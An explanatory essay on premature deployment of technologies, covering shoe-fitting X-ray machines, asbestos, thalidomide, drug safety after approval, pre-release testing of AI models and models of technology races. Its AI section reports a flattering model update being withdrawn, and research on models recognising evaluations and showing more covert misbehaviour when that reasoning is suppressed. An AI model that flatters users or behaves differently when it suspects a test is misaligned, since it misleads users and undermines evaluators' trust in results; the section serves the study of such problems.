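# Premature deployment of immature technologies as a source of societal harm

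## What makes a deployment premature

Premature deployment is the use of an immature technology at a scale that the knowledge and safeguards of the time do not justify. A technology is immature while people poorly understand how it works or what it does to them, or have not yet developed the safeguards it needs. The idea applies to drugs, chemicals, aircraft, software in public administration, social media and artificial intelligence. Premature deployment can do damage even when a system behaves as intended and people adopt it in good faith. Most writing on technological risk centres instead on accidents caused by unintended behaviour, or on deliberate misuse.

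### The shoe-fitting X-ray machine

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope, an X-ray machine used in shoe shops for about half of the twentieth century, is a small, well-documented example of premature deployment. Customers put their feet into an opening near the bottom of a wooden cabinet, directly above the X-ray tube. The machine showed a live image on a fluorescent screen, and the customer, a parent and the salesperson could look down through three viewing ports at the bones of the feet inside the outline of the shoes. According to *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a history from the health physics collection of Oak Ridge Associated Universities, the only shielding between the feet and the tube was a millimetre of aluminium, and the usual viewing lasted 20 seconds.

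Several people claimed to have invented the shoe-fitting fluoroscope, but Jacob Lowe, a Boston physician, has the strongest claim. During the First World War he built a device that X-rayed injured soldiers' feet with their boots on, so that he could examine large numbers of them faster. In 1920 he showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention, and a British firm was soon selling a similar machine, the Pedoscope. By the early 1950s, about 10,000 machines were in use in the United States, 3,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,000 in Canada, according to estimates given by ORAU.

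The danger of X-rays was old news by then. Lambert, in *Radiation*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, traces the first reports of injury to 1896, the year after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays. Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm to radiation damage and died in 1904. Between 1900 and 1904 a Boston dentist, William Rollins, published more than 200 papers urging physicians to use the smallest possible exposure. What the specialists of the 1920s missed was the delayed harm. Their proposed limits dealt with immediate effects such as reddening of the skin, and Lambert sees no sign that they expected cancer to follow years later. They did not even have an agreed unit of exposure until 1928, when they adopted the roentgen. (A hundred roentgens come to roughly one gray, today's unit of absorbed dose.)

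Nobody published data on exposure in shoe shops until the late 1940s, according to Wisconsin 101, a local history project. By then the machines had been on sale for more than 25 years. In 1949 Charles Williams of the Harvard School of Public Health reported on twelve working machines, whose beams delivered between 0.5 and 5.8 roentgens a second to the feet. In 1946 the American Standards Association had set a limit of 2 roentgens in a five-second exposure, with no more than twelve such exposures a year for a child. Even the weakest beam Williams measured would have delivered 2.5 roentgens in five seconds, and the strongest 29. Other surveys found lower peaks. One set of measurements from the late 1940s gave 7 to 14 roentgens for a 20-second viewing, with more than 60 per cent of inspected machines over the limit, and the European Society of Radiology's *Shoe Salesmen + X-rays = ‘Pedoscope’*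 gives a range of 12 to 107 roentgens a minute. Lambert's figure of 1 roentgen a minute is far below all of these and is probably too low for the feet.

Nobody knows how many customers shoe-fitting X-ray machines injured, but ORAU found no reported customer injuries. Staff fared worse, because many put their hands into the beam to squeeze the shoe. One saleswoman who had used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis of the hands, and a shoe model was burned so severely that she lost her leg.

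Shoe-fitting X-ray machines disappeared slowly and unevenly. Professional bodies issued warnings in the early 1950s, and in 1953 the US Food and Drug Administration advised against using the machines on children, according to Open Oregon, an online textbook. Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957. Wisconsin 101 counts 34 states with bans by 1960, but Lawrence (2008) counts only 33 by 1970. The British government was slower to act. In February 1958, a minister was still considering the manufacturers' comments, and the MP Frank Allaun asked him whether the machines' "gimmick value" was equal to the risk to children (Hansard, 1958). A department store in West Virginia was still using one illegally in 1981, according to the Museum of Quackery's *Shoe Fitting X-Ray Device*. Lost sales appeal may have mattered more than the bans. Wisconsin 101 gives it as the main reason for the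 decline, since by the late 1950s an X-ray machine was more likely to put off a well-informed parent than to attract one.

### Three kinds of immaturity

A technology can be immature because it works unreliably, because nobody knows its effects, or because society lacks the rules and skills to use it safely. The fluoroscope was immature in all three ways to some degree.

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was of doubtful reliability. It showed only a flat view of the foot from above, and Wisconsin 101 notes that articles in the shoe trade's own press rarely claimed it improved fit. They recommended it as scientific backing for the salesman's advice and as a way to steer customers towards more expensive shoes. The historians Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation*, called it "an elaborate form of advertising". Its radiation output also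 varied more than tenfold across the twelve machines in Williams's sample.

Physicians knew about burns, but they did not know what a small dose, repeated over a childhood, would do decades later. For a quarter of a century, nobody had checked how large the dose in a shop was.

The missing rules and skills are easier to overlook because they are not properties of the device. Lambert notes that there were no specific legal regulations on radiation safety at the time, only recommendations, and that Britain first put such rules into law in 1961. One advertisement from the late 1940s promised an accurate fitting even from a "Saturday extra" with a few weeks in the job, making it a selling point that anybody could operate the machine. The District of Columbia later allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate the machines, and Massachusetts only licensed physicians, in effect ruling that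 such staff were not qualified to use them.

The three are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Engineers can often fix unreliability on a test bench. Finding out what a device does to people takes measurement and follow-up, sometimes over decades, and the rules and skills have to come from legislatures, inspectors and training courses. Progress on one problem can also hide a lack of progress on another. In 1950, industrial hygienists issued uniform standards for the machines at the manufacturers' request, which let the manufacturers advertise their compliance. Compliance limited the dose to a child's feet, but there was still no reason for the child to receive one.

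### The delay test

Under the delay test, a harmful deployment was premature if people would have avoided the harm, or suffered much less of it, by adopting the same technology later, with better knowledge or safeguards. Many harmful technologies do not meet this test.

Medical X-rays are about as clear a case of premature deployment as history offers, because doctors who had waited until the risks were better understood would have kept nearly all the benefit and avoided much of the harm. Lambert estimates that the dose to an individual is now perhaps a hundredth of what it was 60 years earlier, and the pictures are no less useful. Some uses have largely stopped. Rollins warned in the early 1900s against X-raying women to diagnose pregnancy. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays during pregnancy to childhood leukaemia, and Lambert cites an estimate that the practice caused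 about 5 per cent of all childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States.

The shoe machine also meets the test, but in its case better knowledge would have prevented the harm by eliminating the market. If shops had first considered buying one in 1950, they would have had Williams's measurements and the conclusion of a 1949 meeting of radiation experts that any dose might carry some risk. Few would have paid $900, the price of Lowe's original model, for an attraction that alarmed parents.

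The fluoroscope belongs with the premature cases because its harm depended on what shopkeepers and parents did not know at the time. It could also fairly be called simply a bad product, since Lambert calls the doses "totally unnecessary", and a pointless exposure is as pointless in 1990 as in 1920. For a device with almost no benefit, there is little difference between advising people to wait and advising them never to use it. The difference is much larger for medical X-rays, which have saved a great many lives.

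A claim that a deployment was premature needs to specify what people would have learned or built during a delay, and how. Shoe-fitting X-ray machines stood in shops for more than 25 years before anyone published a measurement, so nobody learned anything about them simply because time passed. Finding the dose required only one machine and one meter, not ten thousand installations. Knowledge of delayed cancer came from radiologists, more than 200 of whom had died of what looked like radiation-induced disease by 1934, and later from survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan.

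By contrast, the basic problem with a nerve agent has nothing to do with timing. It works reliably, its makers know exactly what it does, and its purpose is to harm. Deploying it later would postpone the deaths, and better knowledge of the chemistry would only make the weapon more effective. Delay would help if the world used the time to agree on a ban and inspect for violations, so even here the value of delay depends partly on the rules.

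### Maturity depends on scale

Whether a technology is mature enough to deploy depends on how it is used, and above all on the scale of that use. Lowe's wartime device used the same rays as the shop machine, but its deployment is hard to call premature, because a physician operated it and had a medical reason to look at his injured patients' feet. Moving the device into shops changed who operated it, how many people it exposed and how they benefited.

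The same evidence could justify testing a new device on volunteers but not selling it to the public. Suppose the device seriously injures one user in 10,000, and nobody yet knows this. A trial on a hundred volunteers has about a 99 per cent chance of injuring none of them. The volunteers have agreed to the risk, and the investigators are monitoring them and can stop the trial. Selling the device to ten million people would injure about a thousand, most of whom nobody is monitoring. Shoe-fitting X-ray machines reached large numbers of people quickly. If each of the 10,000 machines in American shoe shops ran ten times a day for 300 days a year, they gave 30 million exposures a year, and an injury that occurred once in a million exposures would have happened about 30 times a year.

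Engineers grade maturity formally, but in a narrower sense. NASA, the American space agency, developed technology readiness levels to compare the maturity of different technologies before relying on them in a mission. The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* dates the scale to the 1980s, with seven levels at first and nine after a 1995 white paper. At level 1, somebody has observed and reported the basic principles, and NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists a peer-reviewed publication as the condition for leaving that level. Laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4. At level 7, a prototype at or near the scale of the final system works in its operational environment, and at level 8 the completed system passes its tests there. According to *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, level 9 is for technology that has been built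 into a product and has operated successfully in its intended environment.

The scale is awkward to use even for this purpose. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, started from anecdotal reports of difficulty and interviewed 19 practitioners to find out what went wrong in use. The larger limitation here is that a readiness level grades only whether a system performs its function where its builders mean to use it. It does not grade what the system does to bystanders, what happens to users after 20 years, or whether anyone has trained the operators and written the rules. The word "scale" at level 7 refers to the size and completeness of the prototype, not to how many people it will affect. By the mid-1920s the shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a finished product that imaged bones in shops every working day, and it would have had a good claim to level 9 as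 the scale is worded.

### Externality, latency and irreversibility

Some features of a technology make it easier to deploy too early and worse when that happens.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to build or adopt the technology. The shop owner chose the fluoroscope and collected the extra sales, while children and shop assistants were exposed to the radiation. Parents agreed to the viewing, but without knowing the dose. People who never used the machine were exposed too. Williams measured more than 100 milliroentgens an hour ten feet from the front of a cabinet. In its installation instructions, one manufacturer advised placing the cabinet in the centre of the store, facing the ladies' and children's departments, because sales there were heaviest. The advice was meant to attract customers' attention, and its writer had no cause to consider where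 the stray radiation went.

Latency is the time between exposure to a technology and the appearance of its harm. Around the First World War, women who painted luminous dials shaped their brushes with their lips and so swallowed radium. Doctors recorded the first bone cancer among them in 1923, and researchers eventually counted 55 such cancers in a group of nearly 3,000. Until such cases appear, a harmful product looks the same as a harmless one, so people keep adopting it. If the number of users doubles every two years and the harm takes ten years to show, the product will have 32 times as many users by the time the first ones fall ill. Latency also weakens evidence of safety. The lack of reported injuries among customers whose feet were X-rayed in shoe shops is some evidence that the machines didn't cause burns, which appear quickly, but very little evidence that they didn't cause cancers,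 which would have appeared decades later in people who had no reason to connect them with a childhood shoe fitting. *Baring the Sole* (2018), a post on a medical-physics blog, points out that a low dose spread over millions of people is difficult to assess, especially years afterwards.

A deployment is irreversible when people cannot undo the technology's adoption, or its harm, without unacceptable losses. Harm can be irreversible even when adoption is not. Shops could get rid of the fluoroscope cheaply, and ORAU suspects they were glad to, but nobody could take back a dose already received. Other technologies are hard to abandon because investments, habits and dependence build up around them (a process called entrenchment) while people are still discovering their effects. Students of technology call this the control dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when people know least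 about what needs changing.

Irreversibility is also why writers on the long-term future are interested in premature deployment. They argue that some early choices about a powerful technology may persist for a very long time, because later institutions and habits build on them. They also worry about errors so large that there would be no second attempt. Radiation protection improved through a long series of mistakes. As late as 1990, the international body that recommends dose limits concluded that the cancer risk was four to five times its 1977 estimate, and it cut the limit for workers. Learning this way is slow and people die in the process, but it works as long as somebody is left to correct the mistakes. The long-term argument applies only to technologies whose failure could leave nobody to do so. X-ray machines in shoe shops could not have done that, and which technologies could is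 disputed.

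## Why testing before release misses some harms

Careful testing can miss a harm that is too rare to appear among the people tested, or that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. It can also miss harms that arise only when very large numbers of people use the technology, or only among users or in conditions that the test left out. By contrast, almost any test would have revealed the dose from a shoe-fitting X-ray machine.

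### Rare harms and the rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much comfort to take from a trial in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a drug injures a proportion p of the people who take it, and each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. One person escapes injury with probability 1 − p, so all n people in a trial escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the largest p still compatible with an injury-free trial is the one that would produce such a trial 5 per cent of the time:

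(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that if nobody among n people suffers the injury, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to fellow surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. For samples of more than 30, the rule puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate at three divided by the number of operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can therefore rule out a true rate much above 5 per cent, but 5 per cent would still be a high rate for such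 an injury.

If nobody in a drug trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular injury, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the injury's true rate is about 1 in 1,000. The result is therefore compatible with as many as 5,000 injuries among five million users. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about 500 of those users would be injured, but the trial would have had only a 26 per cent chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999^3,000). It would have needed about 30,000 participants for a 95 per cent chance.

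Even if a side effect occurs during a trial, investigators may not be able to tell that the drug caused it. Suppose a drug causes a heart attack in 1 in 10,000 people, and 1 in 100 participants would have had one during the trial anyway. Among 3,000 participants, investigators would expect 30 heart attacks without the drug and 30.3 with it, a difference too small for any analysis to detect.

The 3/n figure is a pessimistic limit on the risk and a poor estimate of its likely size. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits, and that it can distort comparisons between treatments. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using other knowledge about the risk. For example, a drug chemically similar to one that doctors have used safely for decades is probably safer than 3/n suggests.

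The rule also assumes that the injury shows up before the trial ends, that one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others use the product, and that the participants resemble the eventual users. When one of these assumptions fails, a larger trial of the same design doesn't help.

### Harms that take decades: asbestos

Asbestos never went through a trial, but its history shows that a trial of ordinary length would have found little of the harm. Commercial mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, in the same European collection as Lambert's chapter on radiation, traces the first official warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported lung injuries in asbestos workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old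 man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years and said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

The first health study of asbestos workers came only in 1930, when two British officials, Merewether and Price, examined 363 of them. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66 per cent among those with 20 years or more in the job and zero among those with less than four years. Anyone who had followed new workers for three years would have concluded that asbestos was safe. Even the 66 per cent was probably too low, because the study covered only current workers and missed those who had left because they were ill.

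Cancer took longer still. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that workers exposed to asbestos for at least 20 years at a factory in Rochdale, England, had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 Wagner and colleagues linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found exposure in 45 of 47 patients in South Africa, some of whom had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough. The average lag between exposure and mesothelioma was about 40 years, compared with 20 to 25 for lung cancer.

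Such lags create a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories gradually became less dusty, so evidence of disease always concerned the dustier conditions of decades earlier, and people could always argue that present conditions were safe. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that employers were now taking considerable trouble over the dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In 1965 a study of the Rochdale factory suggested that its hazards might have disappeared, but nobody could have known, because too few people had worked in the cleaner conditions for long enough to develop cancer.

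Britain adopted a full ban on asbestos in 1998, but mesothelioma still killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The report attributes most current deaths to the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. About 2,500 people a year died of the disease during the 2010s, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1970s.

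Latency reasonably explains why the cancers were discovered late, but it explains much less about asbestosis, which inspectors could see in 1898. Gee and Greenberg argue that long-term surveys of workers' health and dust exposure were feasible even then. Controlling the dust to prevent asbestosis would also have limited the diseases not yet discovered. They cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

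### Effects that appear only with mass use

A rare side effect can occur from the first user onwards, and a trial misses it only by chance or because it has too few participants. Other effects appear only once many people use a technology. Suppose the developers of a navigation app test it on 20 drivers in a large city, and it sends them down a quiet side street that saves ten minutes. That result is correct for 20 drivers, but if half the city's drivers then install the app, the side street jams, the drivers no longer save time, and the residents have to live with the traffic.

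Chemicals can also cause harm that appears only at scale. CFCs, which were used as refrigerants, damaged the ozone layer only in the quantities released worldwide. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, lists two other possible examples from the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013: the synthetic oestrogen in contraceptive pills, which reaches rivers and lakes, and seed-dressing insecticides, which can affect honey bees. One woman's pills make no measurable difference to a river. Investigators in a clinical trial of the pill would not have looked for effects on rivers or fish anyway, since they monitor the participants' health.

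Before release, developers can only estimate the effects of widespread use, by calculating what a million users would emit or modelling what they would do to one another. These estimates miss any effect that no one has thought of. Developers can instead expand use gradually while measuring what happens to people and places outside the group of users.

### Users and conditions that the test left out

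Asbestos researchers concentrated on factories, where dust controls were comparatively good. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later called this focus a "stupid mistake". In the early 1960s the American physician Irving Selikoff studied people who used the finished product, such as insulation workers. An asbestos company had refused him access to its records, so he used trade union records. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Britain had regulated asbestos dust since 1931, but only in parts of manufacturing.

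Thalidomide is an even starker case because the people it harmed most had not been born. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug in the late 1950s as a sedative without the addictiveness of barbiturates. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe. Doctors soon found that it relieved nausea and prescribed it for morning sickness. Some handed out free samples.

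What testing Grünenthal did on thalidomide is still disputed. *Thalidomide-Revisited* states that only rodent studies had confirmed the drug's safety, while the company maintains that it met the standards of the time. Nobody has settled whether any of the test animals were pregnant, or when the company learned of the danger. Tests on pregnant mice might not have revealed the danger, because mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. According to Vargesson, the disaster was the first demonstration that species can react differently to a drug.

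Thalidomide damages an embryo only if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, when she may not know she is pregnant. A trial could have enrolled thousands of men and non-pregnant women without producing a single case. The rule of three would then have given a low upper limit on the risk, but that limit would not have applied to embryos because no one in the trial was pregnant.

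The first sign of trouble with thalidomide was nerve damage in adults. Leslie Florence, a doctor, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for between eight months and two years. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, they had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cramps and some unsteadiness, which eased when they stopped taking it. In the United States, such reports worried Frances Kelsey, the physician reviewing the drug's application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She was also concerned about its effects in pregnancy and refused to approve it despite pressure.

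Around 1960, doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium began to see babies with phocomelia, a severe shortening of the limbs that can leave the hands attached almost directly to the shoulders. They considered heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation as possible causes, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article on an American doctor who went to Europe to investigate. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the drug thalidomide as the cause. Britain withdrew it that November, most other countries followed by 1962, and the wave of defects then ended. More than 10,000 children had been born with defects, and an unknown number of pregnancies had ended in miscarriage.

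Doctors linked thalidomide to phocomelia within a few years partly because phocomelia was so rare. If the drug had instead made a common heart defect 10 per cent more frequent, it might have stayed on sale much longer.

The US Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked and strengthened the testing for side effects. The first requirement did not address the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and argues that tests on the usual laboratory animals would not have revealed the defects. Vargesson is more favourable, and notes that drug developers now test on several species as well as on cells and tissues in the laboratory, and that no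 comparable disaster has followed. Better tests may not be the only reason. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* observes that doctors now advise pregnant women against almost every drug that is not life-saving, whatever the animal tests found. In 1979 the FDA also introduced labels that graded drugs by their known risk in pregnancy.

Thalidomide easily passes the delay test. Doctors now prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for complications of leprosy, under programmes that check that patients are not pregnant. But these safeguards need to cover everyone who takes the drug. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and more children have been born with thalidomide injuries.

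### What regulators learn after approving a drug

In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 to measure how often safety problems emerge after approval. They counted a drug as affected if it left the market for safety reasons, or if the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or issued a safety communication about a new risk. Seventy-one drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one of these events, and the median delay after approval was 4.2 years, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*.

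This is unsurprising given the trials behind FDA approvals. Earlier work by the same group found that most pivotal trials, the main basis for approval, enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a given injury, the rule of three implies that the trial still cannot rule out a rate as high as 3 in 1,000. A six-month trial also cannot detect harms that take a year to appear.

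*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists 123 safety events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals. A warning often tells doctors to monitor a patient's heart or avoid a particular combination of drugs, and most patients can go on benefiting. It also shows that somebody was still looking for problems after approval. These events therefore don't show that the FDA approved a third of the drugs too early.

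The share of drugs with a safety action after approval also depends heavily on which actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence, and its definition of a safety action includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings. By that definition, 69 per cent of the drugs had a safety action, but manufacturers withdrew only two for safety reasons.

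A longer wait would not necessarily have uncovered these problems, either. Many were found because large numbers of ordinary patients were taking the drugs. To show that an approval was premature, a critic would need to identify a larger or longer trial that would probably have found the harm, and argue that the harm outweighed what patients would have lost by waiting. Caleb Alexander, a drug-safety researcher whom KFF Health News interviewed, suggested taking the most serious cases and asking whether the FDA could have caught them sooner, which nobody can determine from the total alone.

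A more recent study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found a lower figure, with safety actions for 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23 per cent. The study examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened monitoring had made a difference. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That could mean the FDA now finds problems faster, but across all the drugs there was no statistically significant change in timing.

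### Testing AI models before release

AI developers face several of the same problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and real-world behaviour. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer through shortcuts that do not work in practice. The report also cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers when real people used them. Some failures are also unforeseen. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering.

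Rare failures matter more for AI models than for most products because the models are used so heavily. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million requests, a test with 100,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it, while a billion requests from the public would produce about a hundred cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way around this limit. Its method estimates how probable a bad answer was for each test request, even when that probability is tiny, rather than recording only whether one appeared. The highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows, which makes it possible to extrapolate to much heavier use. The paper's forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as had been tested. Developers must still specify which behaviour they are worried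 about.

Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same in a trial as in a pharmacy, a language model may respond differently when its input looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether models can recognise evaluations, points out that a model may behave better because it is being evaluated, or worse because the situation is evidently simulated and nothing is at stake. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The experimenters observed more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less when they introduced such reasoning. Because they changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that such reasoning affects behaviour.

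Developers can partly measure whether a model recognises tests by comparing how often it says it is being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports similar rates for most of its tests, except one on attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

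More realistic tests should help, and some researchers now build them from records of real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that this approach is limited because many of the dangers evaluators most want to test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models. Researchers therefore have no records of real use from which to build these tests, and the task itself can suggest to a model that it is being tested, however realistic the setting.

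## Why developers and adopters move too early

Testing can miss problems, but developers also release technologies they suspect are undertested. A company that would prefer to wait may release early because it fears a competitor will. If many organisations could release the same technology, the most optimistic one may do so even if all the others would wait. Within a company, managers facing a deadline may not hear about their engineers' doubts, or may go ahead despite them.

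### A model of a technology race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. The paper is about AI, but the model fits any technology that greatly rewards whoever develops it first.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score deploys its technology. The technology works with probability equal to the winner's s, regardless of the other teams' precautions. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

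A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a loss. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Cutting precautions stops paying when the gain equals the loss:

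s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

At this point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as µ grows, because precautions can change a score by at most 1 and differences in skill are usually larger than that when µ is large.

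Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. A narrow lead therefore makes for a dangerous winner. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

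| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know everyone's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters greatly. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

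These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the first team to deploy ends the race, that precautions always slow a team down, and that the teams choose once, without being able to watch one another or make a deal. In many real markets, several companies can succeed and customers will pay for safety. The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Still, the model shows that a race can be dangerous even when every team would suffer fully from a disaster.

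### When rivals hold back

Later models, including the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), let developers deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The paper studies rival states and finds that a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version because it has little other chance of winning. The shared risk falls if it catches up. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

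Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can lead competitors to take more risk, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. Suppose two rivals use a modest version of a technology with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, because the powerful version has a 40 per cent risk. If researchers halve the risk of the powerful version, both rivals may switch to it, raising the risk they face from 5 per cent to 20. This can happen only when competitors are not already using the riskiest version.

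Economists also disagree about whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information was safer than private information unless a small lead was almost certain to win the race.

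*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, the only stable outcome of the main type the paper studies is "pacing", in which the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Firms that care only about profit can therefore restrain themselves without a regulator, provided that a disaster would hurt them badly enough. Secrecy makes this harder, because a firm that abandons pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a one-off race, teams use information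 only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms in this model can also use it to respond to cheating.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

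A later search of the data for other patterns showed that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. The effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without a race.

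### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful technology can also reach the public without rivalry or selfishness. Suppose ten organisations could each release the same harmful technology. They all want what is best for society and judge the evidence independently, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the technology is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 per cent. With N organisations and an individual error rate of p, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

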